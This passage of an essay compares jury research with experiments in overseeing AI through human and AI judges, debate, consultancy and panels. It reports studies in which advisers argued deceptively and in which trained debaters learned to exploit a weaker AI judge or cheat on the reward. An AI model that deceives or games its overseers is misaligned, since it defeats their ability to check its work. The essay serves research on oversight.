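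A designer can look for such a bias more directly than a court can. A court can't try the same defendant twice under different names, but a designer can give two randomly chosen groups of overseers the same question, change one irrelevant detail for one group, and compare the answers. The comparison has to cover the kinds of question where the bias occurs, because an average over all questions can hide it. In Gothenburg, the Sweden Democrats' effect didn't show up in the average of all cases, only in particular groups of defendants, such as those with Arabic names or those under 21.

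## How often juries are right

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that people's answers are reliable and fair enough for how they are used. Researchers can test a jury's fairness by changing the defendant's name and comparing the verdicts. To test its accuracy, they would have to know what happened, and cases seldom go to trial when anyone knows that for certain.

Studies of juries often measure agreement or consistency instead of accuracy. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Agreement is the share of cases in which two decision-makers, such as a judge and a jury, reach the same verdict. Consistency is how often different juries would reach the same verdict in the same case. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge and a jury who believe the same lying witness will both be wrong. Inconsistency does show error, because conflicting verdicts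 in the same case can't all be correct. In the defamation experiment on verdict forms, 14 juries that heard the same recording reached a general verdict, 9 for the employer and 5 for the maid. If the case had one right answer, at least 5 of those juries were wrong.

A verdict can also be "correct" in two senses. Suppose a man committed a burglary but the prosecution has little evidence against him. An acquittal is correct under the rules of a trial, which require proof, but it is wrong about what he did.

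### Judges and juries on the same cases

Kalven and Zeisel's survey from the 1950s compared juries' verdicts in 3,576 trials with those that the 555 presiding judges would have given. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partly repeated it with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Leaving out hung juries, the results were very similar:

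| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older trials and 77% of the newer ones. Counting each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal, as Kalven and Zeisel did, gives 78% and 75%. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. If each had picked verdicts at random but convicted at their usual rate, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

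When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. It acquitted in 89% of the disagreements in the 1950s and 76% in the newer study. Some of these acquittals may have been jury nullification, but confusion doesn't seem to explain many of them. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the trials where the judge thought the evidence simple and 81% of those where the judge thought it moderately complex. They agreed in only 7 of the 13 trials with highly complex evidence, but 13 trials are too few to settle the matter. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that juries mostly want stronger proof than judges do. When judges rated the strength of the evidence at the middle of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time.

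Agreement varied widely by location, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, where juries were, if anything, slightly harsher than judges. In *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2013) found 91.4% agreement in the first three years of South Korea's jury system, with juries again more lenient than judges. But Korean juries only advise the judge, who knows their verdict before deciding, so some of that agreement may come from judges deferring to juries.

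### From agreement to accuracy

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, showed how to estimate accuracy without knowing the right verdict in any single case and without assuming that the judge is right. For the newer trials, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Judge and jury disagreed in 23% of the trials, and one of them must have been wrong each time. The less accurate of the two was therefore wrong in at least 11.5% of trials.
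2. They may also have agreed on a wrong verdict. Suppose that each is right with probability p and that their errors are independent. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², so their rate of agreement is r = p² + (1 − p)².
3. Solving for p gives p = ½(1 + √(2r − 1)). If r is 0.77, p is about 0.87. For the 1950s trials, r is 0.80 and p is about 0.89.
4. The equation has a second solution, because a judge and a jury who were each right only 13% of the time would also agree in 77% of trials. Agreement alone can't rule this out. Spencer took the higher figure, which assumes that judges and juries are right more often than not.

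The assumption about independent errors is doubtful, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses and may share the prejudices of the same community. Shared errors make them agree more often than independent ones would, and the formula mistakes this extra agreement for accuracy. Spencer calculated how far the estimates would fall:

| Assumption | Jury accuracy, 1950s | Jury accuracy, 2000–2001 |
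|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 89% | 87% |
| Shared error adds 6.5 points of agreement | 84% | 82% |
| Shared error adds 13.7 points of agreement | 78% | 76% |
| Judge is 10 points more accurate, independent errors | 84% | 82% |

For example, suppose that in 10 of every 100 trials a convincing liar leads both judge and jury to convict an innocent person. If they still disagree in 23 of the 100, they agree in 67 of the remaining 90, or 74%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85% in those 90 trials, which is about 76 correct verdicts out of 100. The jury's accuracy is therefore about 76% instead of 87%, even though the agreement rate is still 77%.

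Spencer therefore treated 87% as an upper estimate. It would be too low if juries were more accurate than judges, or if each tended to be right where the other was wrong, but he thought both unlikely. The same formula could estimate the accuracy of two AI overseers that answer the same questions, but it would be nearly useless for two copies of one model, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

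To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer used the ratings that judges and jurors in the newer study gave to the strength of the evidence. A statistical model sorted the trials into those where the defendant was probably guilty and those where he probably wasn't, by looking for patterns in the ratings and verdicts. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, gives these estimates:

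| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 83% | 88% |
| Chance that an innocent defendant is convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Chance that a guilty defendant is acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |

On these figures, judges made fewer mistakes overall, but juries protected innocent defendants better. Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The juries made about 1.4 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, while the judges made far more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals.

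The estimates are fragile. The five-point gap in overall accuracy is no larger than its standard error. Leaving out the five of the 271 trials in which jurors convicted despite rating the evidence weak cuts a jury's estimated chance of convicting an innocent defendant from 25% to 17%. The model also does not account for false evidence that misleads both judge and jury, and its "innocent" group may include guilty people against whom the evidence was weak. Spencer warned against applying the numbers to other trials, since the four courts were not a random sample.

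### Exonerations

Exonerations, in which the authorities clear someone after a conviction, come closer to revealing the truth, but counting them misses every undiscovered error. In 2006 the U.S. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. That figure came from comparing known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, with all felony convictions. About 95% of those felony convictions come from plea bargains, and hardly anyone reinvestigates them.

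Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied death penalty cases, which lawyers and courts examine most closely. Of 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. Many others had been resentenced to life in prison, and their chance of exoneration then fell to about an eighth of what it had been because the search for errors largely stopped. Others had been sentenced too recently for anyone to have completed such a search.

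Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. At each point after conviction, they calculated the rate of exoneration among prisoners still under threat of execution, then combined these rates. They estimated that if everyone stayed under that threat for 21.4 years, 4.1% would be exonerated, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. They considered this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent prisoners are never cleared. Some exonerated people may be guilty, but even if 10% were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7%.

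The result can't be applied to burglary or fraud. Prosecutors may take a murder to trial on weaker evidence because someone has died, and the police may be under more pressure to find a culprit. The result also doesn't contradict Spencer's estimate that 10% of the jury convictions he studied were wrong, since those convictions were for other felonies. DNA tests of old evidence can be used to check convictions that didn't lead to a death sentence, but they are often inconclusive. In a study of sexual assault convictions in Virginia from 1973 to 1987, two-thirds of the tests couldn't show whether the DNA came from the convicted person, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

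We also learn almost nothing about wrongful acquittals from exonerations, because few people reinvestigate a defendant after a jury has cleared him. Exonerations are more useful for showing why wrongful convictions happen. Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* summarises the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which covers 147 people. Perjury or false accusations contributed to 72% of these cases, official misconduct to 71%, and false or misleading forensic evidence to 29%. In Europe the most common factor was a false confession, present in 51 of the 144 cases in *European exonerations*. A judge sitting alone would have heard much of the same false evidence, so these are the shared errors that Spencer's basic formula leaves out. Even a jury that reasons well can convict an innocent person if the people who supply its evidence are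 dishonest or careless.

### What a group adds

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to show why a jury should do better than one person. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75% of the time.

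A majority of eleven magnified a shared prejudice by the same arithmetic. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

Voters can fail to be independent even if they never speak to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, anything that influences several voters creates a correlation between them, whether it is a witness they all heard or the heat in the courtroom. Suppose that in 60% of cases the evidence points the right way and each voter is right 90% of the time. In the other 40% it is misleading, and each is right only 15% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the group no longer helps:

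| Number of voters | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, shared evidence that sometimes misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

When the evidence is misleading, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Defenders of Condorcet's jury theorem can restore independence, one of its two conditions, by considering each body of evidence separately, because voters' remaining errors may then be unrelated. But the theorem also requires each voter to be right more than half the time, and misleading evidence puts each voter below that. In most realistic decisions, the two conditions don't both hold.

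The theorem is therefore a poor reason to think that large groups are nearly infallible, although a group can still reduce errors that its members don't share, such as one juror's lapse of attention. Panels of judges in AI debate have the same limitation. The theorem also applies only to a majority vote on a single question. It doesn't show how to combine votes on several linked questions, where the doctrinal paradox can arise, or how well a jury does when it must be unanimous.

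### Whether jurors should deliberate

Real jurors don't just vote. They talk, which may correct their mistakes but also makes their errors less independent.

*Waiving jury deliberation* (Poama, 2020) reviews experiments on the effects of jury deliberation and finds mixed results. In a 1983 study by Reid Hastie and colleagues, 59% of individual jurors remembered the testimony accurately, compared with 93% of juries after deliberation. But in a 2002 study, deliberation improved recall by only 1% for central facts and 6% for peripheral ones. The most confident jurors tended to lead the discussion but were not always the most accurate. Jurors also became more confident after deliberating, whether or not they were right.

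Some experiments found that deliberation helped jurors notice flaws in expert evidence, while another found at best a very weak effect. In one study, deliberation removed a bias in favour of attractive defendants, but in another the bias appeared only after jurors had deliberated. In 1999, Norbert Kerr and colleagues found that deliberation reduced bias when the evidence made conviction very likely or very unlikely but increased it in cases between the two, which might explain some of these contradictions. Judges and juries also disagree most on these middle cases. In the newer judge-jury study, they disagreed in 30% of trials where the judge rated the evidence as medium, compared with 14% where the judge thought the case for conviction was strong.

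The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Should Juries Deliberate?*, argues that jurors shouldn't deliberate. Scientists trust a result more when several independent tests confirm it, and jurors who have persuaded one another are no longer independent. As alternatives, he considers having jurors vote separately, averaging their estimates of the probability of guilt, or using the Delphi method, a structured exchange in which people revise their estimates over several rounds. He also finds the usual defence of deliberation circular. Courts need jurors to deliberate because a verdict must be unanimous, and they defend unanimity partly because it makes jurors deliberate more thoroughly.

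Hedden is right that jurors lose independence when they deliberate, but deliberation is still worthwhile if it makes their verdict more accurate. Suppose that eleven jurors who vote separately are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 75% of the time. They should talk if discussion would lead them all to one answer that is right 80% of the time, even though they would then count as a single voter, but not if that answer would be right only 70% of the time. Jurors who have all heard the same misleading witness also have less independence to lose, and during discussion one of them may point out the flaw in his story.

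The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed keeping deliberation but requiring guilty verdicts from two separate juries to convict. If the juries' errors were independent, Spencer's estimates imply that this would cut an innocent defendant's chance of conviction from 25% to about 6%, while raising a guilty defendant's chance of acquittal from 14% to 26%. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because both juries would hear much of the same false evidence.

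Poama proposes that defendants should be able to choose to have jurors reach a verdict without deliberating. Legislators can deliberate again about a bad law, but jurors can't reconsider a verdict, so Poama thinks courts shouldn't impose an unreliable procedure on the defendant, whose interests are most at risk. Offering the choice respects the defendant's interests but might not make verdicts more accurate, because a guilty defendant would choose whichever procedure seemed more likely to acquit him.

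### Mock juries and real trials

Most evidence about deliberation comes from mock juries. Unlike a court, an experimenter can give many juries the same trial, change one detail for some of them, and attribute any difference in verdicts to that detail. But mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and many read a short summary instead of watching a trial. Many also decide alone, which can change the result. In the asbestos experiment, splitting the trial affected who won only when jurors decided individually.

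Experiments may also lack a known right answer. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) tried to supply one by treating trials like questions in an exam without an answer key. In a test with 1,318 adults and five short cases, its statistical model consistently identified the verdicts that followed the judge's instructions on the law as the correct ones. This method measures whether jurors apply the law properly to the evidence they receive, but it can't detect a false confession that everyone believes.

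In studies of real trials, the jurors face real stakes, but the judges they are compared with give only mock verdicts, reporting what they would have decided. These trials are also not typical of all prosecutions, because lawyers settle many cases before trial, partly by predicting what a local jury will do.

Both methods nevertheless point to the strength of the evidence as the main influence on verdicts. In Kassin and Sommers's experiment, admitting the incriminating phone call raised the conviction rate from 24% to 79%, while the average effect of a defendant's race in mock-jury studies is only a few percentage points. Real juries showed a similar pattern in the data that Eisenberg and colleagues analysed:

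| Evidence for conviction | Juries that convicted, by the judge's rating | Juries that convicted, by the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 46% | 17% |
| Medium | 61% | 61% |
| Strong | 87% | 98% |

Jurors filled in their questionnaires after the verdict, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify it. The judges rated the evidence before they knew what the jury had decided, so their ratings are a better test. Those ratings were less strongly related to the verdicts, but juries still convicted nearly twice as often when the judge thought the evidence was strong as when the judge thought it was weak.

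Jurors' answers to questionnaires and their verdicts in real trials point to different standards of proof. When Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked people to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a probability, 106 judges gave an average of 89% and 25 jurors gave 79%. The jurors set almost the same standard for civil cases, at 77%, while the judges set a lower one, at 61%. These answers suggest that juries should convict more readily than judges, but in real criminal trials they convict less readily. Jurors may demand more proof when judging a real defendant than when filling in a questionnaire. Mock-jury experiments are therefore better for learning what influences a verdict than for predicting how often real juries will convict.

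## Experiments with overseers who see only part of the task

Unlike courts, researchers who test AI oversight can ask questions whose answers they already know. Their experiments are few and small compared with the research on juries. In some, overseers see only part of an argument. In others, they can't read the document the question is about, and in others still, they see everything but don't know the subject.

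### One step of an argument

The overseers whose position was closest to a juror's took part in a test that Ought published in 2020. Each trial used a film review by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert on Ought's staff read the whole review and wrote a true or false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with a tree of subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined each step.

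The people who judged these trees never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and the quotations for and against it. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had picked up context from the other steps, and discarded the answers of those who had.

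Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees and on shorter versions of them. The main claim was true in 24 trees and false in 25. A full tree had about four steps, and each step had seven or eight judges on average. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

People who saw a claim without any evidence were at chance, with a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike. Evidence helped, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' ratings of each step:

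| A step passes if | Accepted claims that were true (precision) | True claims accepted (recall) | Claims classified correctly (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly the lowest rating is above 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| nearly the lowest rating is above 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| the rating a quarter of the way up is above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| the middle rating is above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

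The first row is the best result, but Ought found it by trying out settings after collecting the data, so new trees would probably give a worse one. The rule in that row classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have classified 25 correctly. Under this rule one sceptical judge can get a claim rejected, much as one juror can block a unanimous verdict. It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

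The rule had to be this strict because the judges' ratings of the same step varied widely. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, including most of those with false claims.

Larger trees would run into the conjunction problem. Ought's best result, 42%, is what four independent steps would produce if each passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim with twenty steps would pass only 1.5% of the time. Ought expects larger trees to do better because each step could be simpler, but each of the twenty steps would have to pass about 96% of the time just to match the 42%.

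Some judges went wrong because they lacked the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film was about "high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one activist had finished college, but no short quotation did. A judge who reasoned perfectly from the quotations would still have been misled, like a juror who hears a confession but not how the police got it.

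In eight of the nine false positives that Ought examined, judges failed to notice that some of the evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

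True claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer may show that a film is good by describing it warmly for two paragraphs without ever saying so. Someone who reads both paragraphs can easily make that judgment, but it is hard to support with a few short extracts. This is direct evidence against the first premise of the argument from precedent, that narrowing a question loses nothing that matters. However, the experts' mistakes in choosing claims and evidence also contributed to most of the rejections of true claims.

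### Ten-minute turns

An earlier experiment, which Ought helped to run in late 2018, divided the work by time. Volunteers took turns at programming problems that one person might solve in 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed on their code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four.

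The work was spread unevenly, and the organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, so the experiment can't show how much working in turns hurt performance. Some players spent their whole turn reading ten pages of notes. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end, although 41 people had worked on the problem. Players made progress more easily when the previous player had left a job they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

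So a short turn is enough if someone has already divided the problem well. But dividing it requires understanding the whole problem, and a player with ten minutes often didn't have time to understand it.

### Debates about a hidden text

In a debate, the overseer decides the whole question but sees only the evidence the debaters choose. In most early tests, the overseer chose between one right and one wrong answer to a hard question about a science fiction story of roughly 5,000 words.

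The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story. Some workers also saw quotations that writers had selected in support of each answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations made people more accurate, but the arguments added nothing. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), used 16 judges chosen for their skill, allowed up to five minutes, and added a round of counter-arguments. With little incentive to abstain, judges who saw the arguments and counter-arguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw only quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

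Later studies hid the story completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly student debaters, who argued in writing and could reveal short verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison using AI debaters and advisers, with both human and AI judges.

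| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, AI debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI judges, AI debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate probably failed to beat consultancy in the second row because the AI, GPT-4, was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate because AI systems have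 become much more persuasive since 2024.

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why their results differed from the earlier ones. Their debates went on until the judge was ready to decide, so a debater always had to expect a reply. Judges could also ask questions. They couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas judges who had a few minutes to read it may have learned enough on their own to ignore the arguments.

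The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has some of the text and a set of useful quotations. The later studies asked whether debate between two opposed advisers is better than consultancy, in which a single adviser may be lying. A judge with no other access to the story can gain from debate just because the debaters reveal evidence. But this can't fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because judges saw less of the story in human debates (3.5% on average) than in human consultancies (5.8%) and were still more accurate. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to reveal that evidence.

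This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that people can judge well from a small part of the evidence, as long as someone with full access wants to expose what each side leaves out. Ought's judges had less of this protection because the person opposing the claim could only quote.

### An adviser who is usually right

An adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak competitor. A judge who always agrees with such an adviser will be right only half the time, so judges have good reason to be suspicious. Real AI systems are usually right, which makes their mistakes harder to catch.

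Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this more realistic situation. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its initial answer.

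Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it helped when the model's initial answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. It is still the most important comparison for oversight, because an overseer who agrees with everything will look 99% accurate if the model is right 99% of the time, but will catch none of its errors.

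In 72 cases, participants gave the right answer after the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer by questioning it from several angles. These methods would work less well against a more capable model that gave a consistent but false account.

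In the second study, which gave people better conditions, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read the model's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten other people who did the research with no AI help averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to conclude that the AI was useless, but it didn't help much here.

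The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have counted anything that supported part of the model's explanation as support for its conclusion. In the second half of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stressed that their results concern a few simple methods, not AI oversight in general.

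Designers could hide the model's answer from overseers until the overseers have formed their own view, just as designers could delete the earlier scores that biased AI judges. But Recchia and colleagues warned that people could guess the model's answer and be biased by it even if they never see it. For example, someone deciding whether a highly capable model is trustworthy can easily guess that it claims to be, and may be inclined to believe it.

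### Judges who start with an opinion

The judges in the story debates had no reason to prefer one answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who might prefer one. They surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease, such as whether surgical masks block viruses better than homemade ones, before and after a debate or a consultancy.

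Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. When judges began with the right answer and a single dishonest adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time.

These people's opposing views had little effect on their initial answers. The mainstream group was right about 64% of the time at the start and the sceptics about 61%. The experiment therefore shows that debate helps people from both camps, but it is weaker evidence on whether debate can overcome a strong bias.

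In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the questions more closely to what people believed. They chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about the subject in general. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept a false statement about how the American government treated them in the 1970s. The judges knew much less than the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody hid a document from them.

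Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change, although the adviser made people more confident.

The size of this benefit is uncertain. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged a debate and 80 had an adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final lead was only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. With 92 people, even 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate moved more people toward the right answer than away from it, but many were still wrong at the end.

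### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. Groups did best with weighted voting, in which confident judges' votes count for more. They scored 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, compared with 43.1% and 62.5% under an ordinary majority vote.

Most of that gain came from the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after reading it, so an ordinary vote added only about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. Condorcet's theorem predicts a larger gain for independent voters, but these groups were small, and people who read the same debate may be misled by the same argument. Carro and colleagues formed the votes from answers that people had already given, so nobody voted knowing that others would too.

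Weighted voting may have done better because judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. After a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Designers could therefore send less confident answers to someone else. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, however, confidence rose as wrong answers became more common, so designers would have to check whether confidence predicts accuracy for each kind of task.

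In another part of the experiment, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This fits Hedden's view that jurors could skip deliberation. However, jurors deliberate for longer and have to agree, and these people had already read both sides' arguments.

Discussion did more harm among copies of one AI model. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even without that requirement, the copies tended to give in to the majority. A copy gave up its answer 26% of the time when it alone was right, but only 18% of the time when it alone was wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personalities. Using more copies did not reliably help.

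### AI judges

A developer who wants millions of judgments will have to get most of them from AI. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment gained little from debate overall. When the judges had no assigned opinion, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so debate could add little. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment couldn't have known the answers without the story, and they gained far more from debate.

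Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that saw everything. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In debates, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues' scoring of the judges gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

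The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. With a critic, these judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. gpt-oss-20B, a judge that the critic didn't help, did so in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 31% with one, when it tended to summarise what the critic wrote as if it were a witness's testimony.

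Five pairs are too few to prove that these two conditions determine whether a pair succeeds, especially since the successful pairs were also the most capable. But a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a judge. The experiment also suggests that the procedure could be shortened, because the critic's first statement brought nearly all of the benefit and further rounds added nothing.

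In all of these experiments, the debaters had finished training before they debated. The original proposal was to train AI systems on the judge's decisions, which gives them an incentive to find the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026 that trained debaters in this way. In the study by Wells and others, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the study by Kenton and others, training with debate led to less cheating on the reward than standard training with AI feedback. If a judge's accuracy is measured before any debaters have been trained on its decisions, the result is therefore likely to overstate how accurate the judge will be during training.

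### Overseers who dislike the purpose of the task

None of these experiments tested overseers who objected to the purpose their answers served. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges had no strong opinions on the questions. Rahman and colleagues' sceptics may have distrusted health authorities, and half of Carro and colleagues' participants began with a false belief, but in both studies people were only mistaken about the facts and had no reason to give an answer they thought was false. Several studies rewarded correct answers with money or a place in a ranking, so honesty was also in the judges' interest.

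In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges could decline to answer if they were unsure. When the researchers increased the reward for abstaining, the abstention rate rose from about 7% to between 20% and 26%. Judges had no reason to abstain as an objection to the task, because they were only choosing between two interpretations of a science fiction story.

Jury research offers a better model for such a test. In the price-fixing experiment, Diamond and Casper told only some jurors what would happen to their award. A researcher could recruit people who strongly favour or oppose trams and ask all of them to estimate the maintenance costs of the same line from the same documents. The researcher would tell half of each group that the estimate will help a city choose between a tram and a bus network. If opponents of trams give higher estimates than supporters only when they are told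 this, partial context removes the bias. If opponents give higher estimates in both cases, the people who weren't told have either guessed the purpose or read the documents differently because of their views. Asking them afterwards what they thought the figure was for would help to distinguish between these explanations.

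## Where overseers differ from jurors

The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that overseers resemble jurors in the respects that matter. It holds only if the difference in scale between their tasks, along with several other differences, doesn't undermine the comparison. A court summons twelve people to decide one case over days or weeks and then dismisses them, while an AI developer may need millions of answers about more work than anyone could read in a lifetime.

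### How little a judge has to read

The original theory of debate showed that a weak judge could settle very hard problems, but not how much of the debate the judge would have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read.

Imagine a computation with s steps, each of which combines two bits by a simple rule. The rule AND, for example, gives 1 if both bits are 1 and otherwise gives 0. One debater, Alice, claims that the final result is 0, and the other, Bob, claims that it is 1. They settle the matter by cross-examination:

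1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own final result is 1, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads which step Bob chose, the result Alice gave for it, and its two inputs, then applies the rule. Bob wins if he has found an error, and Alice wins if he hasn't.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can always find a wrong step to point to, because correct steps would have led to the true result. He can't if her claim is true and she has made no mistakes.

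It takes log₂(s) bits to identify one step out of s, and the judge reads three more to check it:

| Steps in the computation | Bits identifying the step | Bits checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| About 1 million | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| About 1 trillion | 40 | 3 | 43 |

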